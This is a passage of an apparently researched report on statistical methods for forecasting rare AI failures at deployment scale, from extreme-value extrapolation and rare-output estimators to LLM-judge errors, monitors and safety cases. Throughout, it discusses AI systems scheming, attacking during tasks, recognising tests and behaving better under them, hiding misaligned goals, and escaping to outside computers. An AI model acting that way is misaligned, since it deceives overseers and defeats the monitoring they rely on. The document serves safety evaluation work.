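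Researchers therefore test their methods on substitutes. They can simulate data from a rate they have chosen, which tests the statistics but not the assumptions about the AI system. They can study rare behaviour in small models, where they can check an estimate with billions of runs or calculate the true probability another way. They can also forecast harmless failures that are common enough to count after release, such as the "calculator hacking" whose rate OpenAI's researchers underestimated by a factor of about 20. Success on a substitute is evidence about catastrophes only if the errors a method would make about catastrophes would also appear on the substitute.

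### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

The extrapolation method from Jones and colleagues is one of the few deployment-scale forecasts that anyone has checked against known answers. It models only the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities (a query's chance of producing the bad behaviour), because much of the risk comes from them:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every query in the evaluation set.
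2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that reach it.
4. Extend the line to a share of one in n, where n is the number of deployment queries, and convert the score at that point back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three types of distribution, and the method assumes the Gumbel type. The straight line means that every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor.

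Suppose that the top one in 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10^-6 and the top one in 1,000 has 10^-5. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 5, a factor of 5/6. Applying the same factor for two more tenfold steps shrinks it to 3.47, so the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is about one in 3,000. If the second measurement were 2 × 10^-5, the forecast would be about one in 760. Doubling one input nearly quadruples the forecast, which is why Jones and colleagues warn that forecasts from ten values are sensitive to the particular evaluation set.

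In their misuse experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To obtain known answers with less computation, the researchers mostly computed the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, not of any harmful answer. A separate experiment used 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions to a model) and multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so 1 means a factor of ten. The log-normal method, their baseline, fits a curve to all the queries rather than just the top ten.

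| Quantity forecast | Gumbel method | Log-normal method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest elicitation probability, misuse | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability, misuse | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. The forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten. A reader who sees only the 72% would not expect misses that large.

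The direction of the errors is more reassuring. The Gumbel method underestimated the highest probability in 34% of cases, and the log-normal method did so in 72%. When Jones and colleagues used the forecasts to divide a budget between two models that search for harmful prompts, the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and the overestimates tended to grow with the distance extrapolated.

A smaller experiment sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The average error for the highest probability was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the queries all produced the keyword often enough to measure with 100 to 500 answers each.

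The longest extrapolations cover three orders of magnitude, because checking longer ones would require millions or billions of queries. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend further, but this is untested. Each forecast is a single number without an interval, so an analyst can measure its error but cannot check interval coverage. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the improvements still to be made. Until then, an analyst could treat a factor of ten either way as a rough 72% interval, though this would be reasonable only for similar behaviours, evaluation sets and extrapolation lengths.

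### Estimating rare outputs directly

These forecasts need the probability that each query produces a harmful answer, which takes a lot of compute to measure by repeated sampling. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a single answer per question can miss much of the risk. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful questions when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely next token. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers per question, it answered 74% of the questions harmfully at least once.

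Their solution is importance sampling. They alter the model so that it misbehaves more often, sample k answers from the altered version, and correct for the alteration:

estimated probability = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if a judge labels answer x harmful and 0 otherwise, and p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the original and altered models give that answer. If the altered model gives an answer 1,000 times as often as the original, that answer gets a weight of 1/1,000. Angell and colleagues alter the model by adding a vector to its internal activations. Their comparison with direct sampling leaves out every question for which none of 10,000 answers from the original model was harmful, so it provides little evidence about failures much rarer than one in 10,000.

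Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested much rarer events. They retrained the model to make the event more common, while penalising departures from the original model. Their main test events were harmless, such as a particular token appearing somewhere in the output. Even if the token never appears, its probability can be estimated from the model's next-token probabilities, which gives a precise reference value at rates down to one in a billion. Direct sampling would need about 10^11 outputs to estimate a one-in-a-billion rate with a relative standard error of 10%.

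Importance sampling can be badly wrong when the altered model too rarely produces some of the original model's failures. Most samples then contain none of those failures, so the estimate is too low. Occasionally one appears with an enormous weight, and the estimate is far too high. A sample without these failures looks stable and gives a small standard error, so an interval based on it can be misleadingly narrow. Yang and colleagues say that an analyst cannot use the observed weights to confirm that the altered model covers failures it has not yet produced.

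Weighted ensembles don't alter the model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, let the original model write many answers in parallel and pause at set points. They group the unfinished answers by how likely each seems to turn harmful, copy answers in the likelier groups and drop some of the others. They then adjust the answers' weights so that each group still represents the same total probability. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many runs is correct, even if the groups are poorly chosen.

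A single run can still be far off. In a test with a small story-writing model, about one story in 80,000 was toxic, or 1.24 × 10^-5. One of the best configurations gave an average of 1.29 × 10^-5 over 40 runs, with a spread between runs of 2.00 × 10^-5. A developer who runs the method once can therefore expect an error about as large as the rate. The reference value of 1.24 × 10^-5 is also uncertain, because it comes from about a million direct samples, which would have contained only 13 toxic stories. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 2.1 × 10^-5, so the reported differences of 1% to 4% between the best averages and the reference are too small to rank the methods.

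Adaptive splitting writes a tiny probability as a product of larger ones. If a tenth of the samples pass each of nine successive levels, the overall probability is 10^-9. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies this method to the internal activations of models with one to four layers. It estimates how often a random input makes a given token the model's top prediction, and compares the estimates with counts from about 4.3 billion runs.

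The methods compared err in different directions. Importance sampling over input text often returned exactly zero for the rarest events. An older method, which recombines parts of the activations as though they were independent, gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest events. Splitting gave estimates that were closest to the true values on average but varied more from token to token.

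Which method is best depends on how serious each kind of error is. Splitting beat the older method when the score treated overestimates and underestimates alike, but lost when the score penalized underestimates heavily. An estimate of zero is especially hard to score because common measures of relative error become infinite. Parulekar and Liu propose a score that stays finite and lets the analyst choose how heavily to penalize underestimates. Earlier researchers had dealt with zeros by rescaling each method's output using the true answers, which a developer preparing a release doesn't have.

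| Estimator | Lowest rates tested | Cost compared with direct sampling | Size and direction of error | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Importance sampling, Angell and colleagues | About 10^-4 | 10 to 20 times fewer samples | Mostly agrees where direct sampling finds failures | Point estimate |
| Importance sampling, Yang and colleagues | 10^-9 | Over 800 times less computation, on average, below 10^-7 | On GPT-2, 95% of estimates typically within a factor of 16 below 10^-7; too low if it neglects some failures | Point estimate |
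| Weighted ensemble, Liu and colleagues | About 10^-5 | From half as many samples to over five times as many | Unbiased, but single runs scatter widely | Point estimate; the theory could support an interval |
| Adaptive splitting, Parulekar and Liu | 10^-9 | Direct sampling impractical | Less biased than the older method, but more scattered | Point estimate |

Liu and colleagues prove that their estimate follows a normal distribution once the number of samples is large enough, so an interval could be based on it. With the spread in the story example, that interval would extend well below zero, so the sample was probably too small. Yang and colleagues come closest to a coverage check. They repeat each estimate many times and report how far 95% of the results are from the truth. But they measured their factor of 16 on chosen tokens in GPT-2, a model with about 120 million parameters, so it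 can't be used as an interval for harmful actions by a modern agent.

### Which intervals hold up in small evaluations

For ordinary test scores, analysts do have intervals, and simulation can show which ones contain the true value as often as they are supposed to. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated evaluations with fewer than 100 items, using pass-or-fail results, continuous scores and ratings from 1 to 5. The simulation results determine the default methods in evalstats, an open-source statistics toolkit.

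Bootstrap intervals, which are built by repeatedly resampling the observed results, were too narrow nearly everywhere. On paired pass-or-fail data, where two systems attempt the same items, none of the bootstrap methods reached its stated coverage even with 100 items. In a demonstration with real data, Arawjo compared eight prompts on random draws of 20 items from a set of 120. The 95% intervals from one common bootstrap contained the true difference between two prompts 88% of the time, and those from a version meant to improve on it did so 82% of the time. The bootstrap would be useless for the running example, because resampling 3,000 clean results always gives 3,000 clean results, and the interval for attack propensity would run from zero to zero.

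Arawjo adopts a frequentist framing for practical reasons. Simulation can check coverage, which provides evidence for the toolkit's defaults, and researchers can keep the tests and intervals that they and their reviewers already know. The toolkit aims for slightly more coverage than it states. But some of the best intervals by this standard come from Bayesian methods, including the default for differences between paired ratings. Arawjo calls them confidence intervals for simplicity but acknowledges that they are "technically credible intervals". For paired pass-or-fail data, however, a frequentist interval had better worst-case coverage than a recent Bayesian one.

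Choosing methods by their coverage works well if the simulated failure rates resemble the real ones, which is a substantial assumption for rare failures. Someone who simulated only attack rates below 640 per million would conclude that the Jeffreys limit is never wrong, but at a rate of 650 per million it fails 14% of the time. The choice of rates to simulate has much the same influence as a prior, so a report of simulated coverage should list them.

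### When the judge is wrong

Graders can raise false alarms as well as miss attacks. Suppose an AI grader reviews a million tasks that contain ten attacks. It catches nine of them but also flags one in 1,000 harmless tasks as attacks. It will report about 1,009 attacks, with a 95% interval from roughly 950 to 1,070. A Bayesian interval with a flat prior would be almost the same. Reviewing more tasks would narrow both intervals relative to the estimate, but it wouldn't correct the overcount.

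A judge that agrees closely with human reviewers can still produce false findings. In Arawjo's simulations of comparisons between systems, for many measures of agreement on ratings, the risk of finding a difference that did not exist was highest at values of 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". A judge can rank items much as humans do and still consistently favour one system, for example because it scores longer answers higher. For pass-or-fail labels, higher agreement did lower the risk, but false findings could still occur in about 37% of comparisons at an agreement score of 0.81.

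The remedy that Arawjo recommends is prediction-powered inference. People label a random subset of the items, and the analyst uses it to estimate and remove the judge's average error:

corrected average = judge's average on all items − (judge's average on the subset − human average on the subset)

The interval then includes the uncertainty from both samples. In one constructed example, a judge that rewarded length found no difference between two versions of a writing assistant, with an interval from −1.15 to 0.98 points. After a correction based on 15 human-labelled items per version, the version that wrote shorter text scored 1.43 points higher, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The correction works only if the labelled items are a random subset and nobody has tuned the judge on them.

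The judge's labels still add information. Suppose the judge scores N items, humans label n of them, and the correlation between the two sets of scores is ρ. Together, the labels give about as much information as n/(1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)) human labels alone. With 50 human labels, 1,000 items and ρ² = 0.4, that is about 81 human labels. Arawjo advises against using the judge at all when ρ² is below 0.2.

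This simple form of the method does not work when failures are rare. In the example with ten attacks in a million tasks, 300 random human labels would almost certainly include no attacks and probably no false alarms. The judge would then appear perfect, and the correction would be zero. Arawjo warns that the toolkit has no safeguard for this case yet, and suggests adding a few invented disagreements to the labelled set. For attacks, it is better to have people check every task the judge flags, which removes the false alarms, and to plant known attacks to measure how many the judge misses.

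Suppose the grader of the 3,000 test tasks had recognised 180 of 200 planted attacks. The analyst can divide the 97.5% upper limit on the rate of recognised attacks, 0.123%, by the 97.5% lower limit on the share recognised, 85%. This raises the frequentist bound from 998 to about 1,450 attacks per million. A Bayesian can put a prior on the share recognised, which raises the Jeffreys mean from 167 to about 186. Both corrections fail if the system's own attacks are harder to recognise than the planted ones.

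The rare-output estimators depend on the judge even more. If the judge mislabels one harmless answer in 10,000, the estimated rate of harmful answers can't fall much below one in 10,000, however efficient the sampling. Changing the definition of harm can also bias the estimate. When Liu and colleagues widened their definition of a toxic story and reused the old samples, the importance sampling method from Angell and colleagues gave a rate 58% too low, because its samples were concentrated on stories that met the narrower definition. Weighted ensembles guided by the model's internal representations stayed within about 2%, which is useful to a developer who may have to redefine a failure after an incident.

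### Errors that neither kind of interval includes

Neither the Bayesian nor the frequentist interval widens when the mix of tasks in deployment differs from the mix in the test. If 1% of the work shifts to a kind of task on which the system attacks 1,000 times as often, the overall attack rate rises about elevenfold, and a test without such tasks would not detect the increase.

Small changes in input can have effects of this size. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful questions in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. The chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one question, it rose from 0.02% with the original wording to 45% with the most dangerous rewording. They also used 30% of the rewordings to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were quite accurate. But they split the rewordings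 at random, so both groups contained versions of the same questions. This tests whether the predictions hold for a larger number of similar queries, but not whether they hold for different kinds of queries.

Jones and colleagues also draw their test and deployment queries from the same source. They suggest building test sets from past usage or small trial releases, but note that a trial cannot show how usage will change later.

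Attackers may also adjust their queries to the model, as Jones and colleagues point out, but the simulated misuse queries in their study were not adjusted this way. If an attacker tries 25 wordings and keeps the most effective one, the relevant risk is the highest among the 25. A random test measures the average, so it understates that risk. Tests also understate risk when an AI system recognises them and behaves better during them.

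A Bayesian can allow explicitly for a difference between the deployed rate and the tested rate, for example by putting a probability distribution on their ratio. The test contains no information about that ratio, so the allowance has to come from judgement or from earlier releases. The calculator hacking forecast, with its ratio of about 20, is one data point. A frequentist can multiply the bound by a stated safety factor, but the result is a 95% bound only if somebody can show that the factor is large enough.

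### Comparing the forecast with the deployment record

Deployment records are the best source of such ratios. To use them fairly, a developer has to record the forecast before launch, including the definition of a failure, the version of the judge, the number of tasks and the full predicted distribution. If the developer changes the model or the monitor partway through, the comparison has to start again.

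Missed attacks are hard to count because the monitor did not flag them. A developer who reviews 10,000 random unflagged tasks and finds no attacks can conclude with 95% confidence only that there are fewer than about 300 missed attacks per million. If the true rate is 8.7 per million, the Jeffreys estimate, the review has a 92% chance of finding none.

Caught attacks are more informative. The Jeffreys analyst expects 167 attempted attacks per million tasks and a monitor that catches about 95% of them. Over 100,000 tasks, that means about 16 confirmed alerts and an 82% chance of at least one. The analyst who put half the weight on "never attacks" and half on the Jeffreys prior puts the chance of at least one alert at 0.8%. A single confirmed alert would therefore favour the first analyst by about 100 to 1, while no alerts would favour the second by about six to one. Early deployment might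 therefore settle a disagreement that the 3,000 clean tasks could not. The comparison should use the chance of at least one alert rather than the expected 16, because an operator would probably halt the system after the first.

Because a lack of alerts could also mean that the monitor is missing attacks, the developer should keep planting test attacks after launch.

An upper bound needs a different comparison, since only a high count can contradict it. A rate at the bound of 998 attacks per million would produce about 100 attacks on average in the first 100,000 tasks. If the tasks are independent, 130 confirmed attacks would be very strong evidence that the bound was wrong. Zero attacks would be consistent with the bound but wouldn't show that it was a useful forecast.

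One behaviour in one release is weak evidence about calibration, so a developer should forecast many measurable failures at once. If the developer gives calibrated 90% intervals for the rates of 20 kinds of harmless failure, about two of the observed rates should fall outside their intervals. If the errors were independent, six or more would fall outside only about 1% of the time. The errors usually aren't independent, because one difference between the test environment and real use can shift many rates together. Results from several releases are therefore better evidence about calibration than a longer list of behaviours from one release.

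Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast during deployment as well. The highest elicitation probability seen so far shows how close the model has come to the behaviour, and the line can be refitted to predict how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk. Using real queries also reduces the problem of a test set that doesn't match actual use.

When a system fails more often in deployment than forecast, the developer can look for the cause by replaying a sample of the recorded deployment tasks in the test environment. If the replay reproduces the higher failure rate, the original test had the wrong mix of tasks. If the replay gives the lower rate from the original test, the test environment differs from real use in a way that affects failures, or the system behaves differently when it is being tested.

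## Writing the estimate into a safety case

To justify a deployment using an estimate of missed attacks, the developer also has to argue that the tests are a good guide to real use and that the estimated number is acceptable. A safety case sets out the whole argument so that a reviewer can see which parts depend on data and which on judgement.

### From test results to a claim about deployment

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, divide a safety case into claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. A side-claim is an assumption that a step in the argument needs, and a defeater is a reason to doubt some part of the case. For the bound of 110 missed attacks, the argument has four levels:

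1. **Evidence:** The system made no attack on 3,000 test tasks, and the monitor missed 10 of 200 staged attacks.
2. **Claims about the tests:** On tasks like these, the system attacks at most 0.123% of the time. The monitor misses at most 9.0% of attacks like the staged ones.
3. **Claim about deployment:** Over 1,000,000 tasks, the expected number of missed attacks is at most 110.
4. **Top-level claim:** Deploying the system with this monitor does not pose an unacceptable risk.

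If the trials are independent, the claims about the tests follow statistically from the evidence. To support the claim about deployment, the developer also needs five side-claims. Four are the assumptions behind the 110: the mix of tasks is the same in deployment as in testing, the model behaves the same way in both, the graders recognise attacks, and the monitor catches real attacks as often as staged ones. The fifth is that the monitor runs on every task.

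The top-level claim needs two more things: an estimate of how much harm a missed attack does, and a limit on acceptable harm.

Barrett and colleagues call a step from something measured to something useful a "substitution". In an invented example, no new type of cyberattack has ever caused more than $1 billion of damage within seven days of its detection. The developer substitutes the claim that no new attack made with AI will do so either. Even if the historical record is accurate, the developer still has to explain why attacks made with AI would be no faster or more damaging than earlier ones. Each of the five side-claims in the running example needs a similar explanation.

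### Why 95% confidence in a bound is not 95% confidence in the case

Confidence in a claim is separate from any probability the claim contains. Barrett and colleagues illustrate this with a weather forecaster whose predictions of sunshine are wrong one time in 20. The resulting 95% confidence describes how reliable the forecaster is, and would still do so if the forecast itself were a probability.

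Suppose an assessor gives each of the five side-claims a 90% probability and treats them as independent. The chance that all five hold is then 59%. If they do hold, the credible limit calculated with Jeffreys priors gives a 95% probability that the expected number of missed attacks is at most 34. The argument therefore supports the limit of 34 with a confidence of 0.95 × 0.59, or 56%. The assessor can't do the same multiplication with the frequentist bound, because its 95% is not the probability that the bound is right.

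That 56% is a minimum for the probability that the claim is true, because a claim can be true even if the argument for it fails. For example, the deployment might have a different mix of tasks from the test, but one that gives the system fewer reasons to attack.

Demanding more statistical confidence hardly helps. Using a 99% limit instead of a 95% one raises overall confidence only from 56% to 58%. Even with a 99.9% limit, the assessor would need to be 99% sure of each side-claim to reach 95% overall.

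Making a weaker claim can help more. Barrett and colleagues describe the choice between a strong safety claim that is hard to support and a weaker one that deserves more confidence. The bound of 83,000 missed attacks depends only on the two side-claims about the monitor. Both hold with a probability of 81%, compared with 59% for all five, but this bound is about 750 times as high as the one that needs them all.

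An assessor can also include some of the doubt in the estimate itself. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the system behaves perfectly under test but attacks on one task in 100 in use. If it does, the monitor would miss about 520 attacks in a million tasks. Including this possibility raises the Bayesian mean from 8.7 to about 14, but the 95th percentile only from 34 to about 37. If the chance is 6%, the mean is about 40 and the 95th percentile is about 370. The percentile changes little while this chance is below 5%, so a safety case that reports only the percentile can hide the most serious possibility.

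### Calculating confidence in a whole argument

Barrett and colleagues attempted such a calculation for part of a published safety case template for a cyber inability argument, in which the developer argues that a system cannot cause serious harm through cyberattacks. They used Assurance 2.0, a method described by Bloomfield and Rushby. The developer builds a logically sound argument, looks for defeaters and tries to resolve them, then decides whether the remaining doubts are acceptable. The method applies probabilities only to arguments that have passed the check for soundness.

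To estimate how likely each defeater was to hold, Barrett and colleagues used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then revise their own. The experts were 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, playing 40 roles such as economist or policy analyst. The process stopped after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of the answers fell below ten percentage points. Copies whose answers varied least between rounds received the most weight.

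The panel was first tested on 100 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, all posted after the model's training data ended. It was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters and gave less extreme probabilities. This is weak support for using the panel on safety cases, because good calibration alone doesn't show that it can tell likely events from unlikely ones.

The panel gave seven of the template's eight defeaters a probability between 62% and 73%. These included the possibilities that serious attacks stay undisclosed and that developers have reasons not to shut a system down. The eighth, that a model schemes and gets around the fine-tuning meant to reveal its abilities, got 19%. If the eight were independent and nobody addressed them, the chance that none held would be about 0.03%. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to resolve or reduce most of them with further work.

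Over ten repetitions, the standard deviation for each defeater was between 4 and 7 percentage points. Barrett and colleagues present this consistency as an advantage over human experts, who often disagree. But copies of one model share its mistakes, so their estimates can be close together and still wrong.

Next, they calculated the confidence in one small part of the case, the claim that within seven days the developer can detect a new type of attack and take the system offline. This claim depends on seven components: evidence for each of three stages, a side-claim about each piece of evidence, and a side-claim that no time passes between the stages. Assurance 2.0 offers two ways to combine the probabilities p₁ to p₇. The product method multiplies them, which assumes independence. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubts:

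confidence ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − p₇)]

This is the same reasoning as the Bonferroni correction. Barrett and colleagues list independence among its assumptions, but the inequality holds without it.

With illustrative probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80% for the three pieces of evidence, and similar ones for the side-claims, the product method gave a confidence of about 20%. The sum of doubts gave a negative number, which Barrett and colleagues rounded up to zero. Reaching 95% with either method would require a probability of about 99.3% for each of the seven components. They think this would be extremely difficult, and a complete safety case has many more components.

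Both methods also lower the calculated confidence when a developer improves the argument by writing down an unstated assumption, because each assumption adds another probability below 1. Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to adjust the result upwards to compensate, but then the final number depends on the size of the adjustment. They advise using the numbers only to compare arguments or to decide where more work would help. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantifying confidence in this way and one had a positive view.

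The relative gain from removing a doubt is easier to defend than the overall confidence figure. In the illustrative calculation, removing the doubt about prompt detection raises one probability from 60% to 85%, which increases overall confidence by 42%. Removing the doubt about whether the company would follow its own shutdown procedure raises another from 80% to 90%, an increase of 12.5%. With the product method, these percentages don't depend on the other components, which cancel out. The developer in the running example could decide what to investigate next this way. If an assessor is 70% sure that the system behaves the same in use as under test, and 95% sure that the graders would recognise an attack, settling the first question could raise confidence by up to 43%, and settling the second by only about 5%.

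### How much the evidence contributed

A claim can have a high probability after testing simply because it had a high probability before. In Assurance 2.0, the assessor therefore compares the two, for example by taking the difference between the posterior and prior probabilities or the logarithm of their ratio.

For the conservative assessor who started 90% sure of a low attack rate, the 3,000 clean tasks added 9.4 percentage points to the confidence in a limit of 1,000 attacks per million tasks, but only 0.3 to the confidence in a limit of 20. The resulting 90.3% confidence in the lower limit comes almost entirely from the assessor's starting belief. A reviewer can see this only if the safety case gives the probabilities from both before and after testing.

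Assurance 2.0 also gives more weight to a second piece of evidence that would be surprising if the claim were false. Another 3,000 clean tasks from the same test suite would be unsurprising after the first 3,000, particularly if the concern is that the system recognises the suite. A search of real transcripts that found no attacks would add more support, even if it covered fewer tasks.

### A case that begins only at deployment

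In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise AI safety cases from the standpoint of safety engineering. They argue that AI developers tend to call a system safe because tests before release found nothing wrong. They write that an aerospace system is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that tests such as simulated bird strikes are only one part of the argument for its safety. They want a safety case to begin with development and continue until the system goes out of service.

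They also criticise the template that Barrett and colleagues worked from, because it links evidence directly to the claim that the system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack without explaining why that evidence is enough. A developer who presented the 3,000 clean tasks and the figure of 110 as the whole case for deployment would be open to the same criticism. A fuller case would also cover what the developer did in training to discourage attacks, what the system can access, and what happens after the monitor flags something.

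Feakins and colleagues recommend that developers identify hazards, eliminate or reduce them, and document the remaining risk. A named risk owner then decides whether to accept that risk. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research as an example of risk reduction, in which the rate of scheming fell from over 10% to under 1%. If a rate just under 1% applied to ordinary tasks, there would still be nearly 10,000 scheming attempts in a million tasks. The risk owner therefore needs an estimate of the remaining risk at deployment scale as well as the size of the reduction.

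The criticism is persuasive about the structure of the argument, but it does not give a better way to calculate the estimate. Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to work poorly for frontier AI. Evidence from development can still help with the calculation, because an assessor who claims to be 90% sure, before testing, that the attack rate is low needs grounds for that belief.

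### Risk ratings in words

Anthropic's risk reports resemble safety cases but state their main conclusions in words. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". The analysis took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people, according to the summary of Bowman's (2025) talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*.

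Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, rated four kinds of catastrophic risk:

| Risk | Rating in February 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Sabotage by an AI model | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Very low |
| Known types of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| New types of chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

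Anthropic quantified the severity of the sabotage it considered, giving the example of a 50% proportional increase in the likelihood of a global catastrophe. The summary has no number for how likely such sabotage is.

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It is hard to tell how large this change was. In February, Anthropic had summed up all four ratings by saying that "risks are low for each of our priority threat models", so "low" then included "very low". METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had also said it agreed with the pilot report that the sabotage risk was "low", although Anthropic had called it "very low".

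A later document on the Claude 5.1 models also refers to Anthropic's "increased uncertainty" after the incidents. Uncertainty can increase without the best estimate rising. A probability distribution could show whether the median had moved or only the upper tail, but a one-word rating doesn't distinguish between these cases.

The August report does contain the outline of a calculation. Anthropic divides the expected catastrophic harm from misalignment into harm that arises naturally through eight listed routes, harm that arises naturally through other routes, and harm from misalignment that somebody deliberately engineered. The listed routes include poisoning the training data of future models and escaping to outside computers. Anthropic then divides the harm through these eight routes by type of misalignment: known, unknown and pervasive, or unknown and limited to certain contexts. The expected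 harm from each type is roughly

chance that it exists × expected harm if it does × chance that nobody prevents the harm

This has the same form as attack propensity times miss rate, with the size of the harm as a third factor, but Anthropic rates the factors in words. It rates the chance that known misalignment exists as high, because people have observed it, and the other two factors as low. For unknown pervasive misalignment, it rates the chance that it exists as "very low" and the chance that nobody prevents the harm as "somewhat low".

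Words like these can't be multiplied. If "low" means anything from 1% to 10%, the product of three low probabilities could be anywhere from one in a million to one in 1,000. Two readers could accept every rating in the report and still disagree by a factor of 1,000 about the result.

The factors may also be too low for the same reason. Many of Anthropic's ratings depend on its claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without anyone noticing. If that claim is wrong, misalignment is more likely to exist undetected and harder to stop. Suppose two factors are each 1% if the claim is right and 50% if it is wrong, and there is a 10% chance it is wrong. The average of each factor is 5.9%, and multiplying the averages gives 0.35%. But the average of the product is 2.5%, about seven times as high. An analyst can avoid this error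 by calculating the risk separately for each case and then averaging the results, weighted by the probability of each case.

A reasonable argument for using words is that nobody has measured most of these factors, so a figure such as 0.35% would suggest more precision than Anthropic has. But a stated range would also convey the uncertainty and let readers see what they are agreeing to. Anthropic could keep the words and define each as a range of probabilities.

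The August report also shows how an unchecked assumption about safeguards can be wrong. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes Anthropic's disclosure that the filters had not run on exchanges with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. This gap was still open in February, when Anthropic listed such filters among its protections against chemical and biological weapons. In the running example, the corresponding side-claim is that the monitor runs on every task. Testing the monitor on 200 staged attacks provides no evidence for this, but the developer can check it in the deployment logs.

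### What the outside reviewers relied on

METR has reviewed several of these reports. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". The reviewers had access to an unredacted version of the report and asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. But they found significant problems with the reasoning, and were uncertain about one of the four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. One concern was that the model could recognise artificial tests. Another was that Anthropic's assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour, so it might have missed other problems.

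The reviewers said they would have been less confident in their conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. How much that record should count depends on how likely a dangerous model would be to cause a visible incident in that time. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 1% probability that the model has dangerous goals. If a model with such goals would have had a 50% chance of causing a visible incident by then, a clean record lowers the probability to about 0.5%. If it would probably hide its sabotage or wait for a better opportunity, that chance might be only 10%, and a clean record lowers the probability to just 0.9%. The risk in question is sabotage whose effects appear much later, so a few weeks without major incidents are fairly weak evidence against it.

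A developer also can't use such a record to justify the release that produces it. The record can support a later decision, such as expanding a limited deployment, if the developer states in the safety case beforehand what it will look for and for how long.

METR also noted that Anthropic never said what frequency or kind of misbehaviour would be incompatible with its conclusions. The reviewers classed this as a minor issue, but it matters a great deal for a deployment-scale estimate, because readers can't check a "very low" rating against later events without knowing what would count against it.

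For the separate rating of automated research and development, METR observed that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, because the model had reached the top of most of its autonomy tests. Even if all 16 had given the same answer, the zero-failure formula would show only that fewer than 17% of similar staff would disagree, at 95% confidence, and the staff could still be wrong about what the model could do.

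### A reporting template

A developer can avoid many of these problems by reporting the estimate in a fixed format. The table shows one such format, filled in for the running example.

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Quantity | Expected number of missed attacks |
| Exposure | 1,000,000 tasks, with no change to the model or monitor |
| Data | 0 attacks in 3,000 test tasks; 10 misses in 200 staged attacks |
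| Worst-case bound | 83,000 at 95% confidence, assuming an attack on every task |
| Bound from both tests | 110 at 95% confidence |
| Prior | Jeffreys prior for attack propensity and for miss rate |
| Bayesian mean | 8.7 |
| Bayesian 95th percentile | 34 |
| Chance of at least one missed attack | 76% |
| Mean under other priors | 0.006 to 17 |
| Result that would count against the estimate | A confirmed attack within the first 340 tasks |

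The last entry answers METR's complaint. Under the Jeffreys estimate, there is only a 5% chance that the monitor catches an attack within the first 340 tasks, so catching one that early would suggest that the estimate is too low. The developer has to write this entry before launch, because an early attack is easy to explain away afterwards.

Untested assumptions need their own table, because a list alone doesn't show which ones matter. For each assumption, the developer can describe one plausible way it could fail and recalculate the Bayesian mean of 8.7 under that failure.

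| Assumption | A way it could fail | New mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same mix of tasks | 1% of tasks are of an untested kind on which the system attacks 1,000 times as often | 96 |
| Same behaviour in use as under test | The system recognised nine in ten of the test tasks and behaved well on those | 87 |
| Monitor catches real attacks as often as staged ones | It misses real attacks four times as often | 35 |
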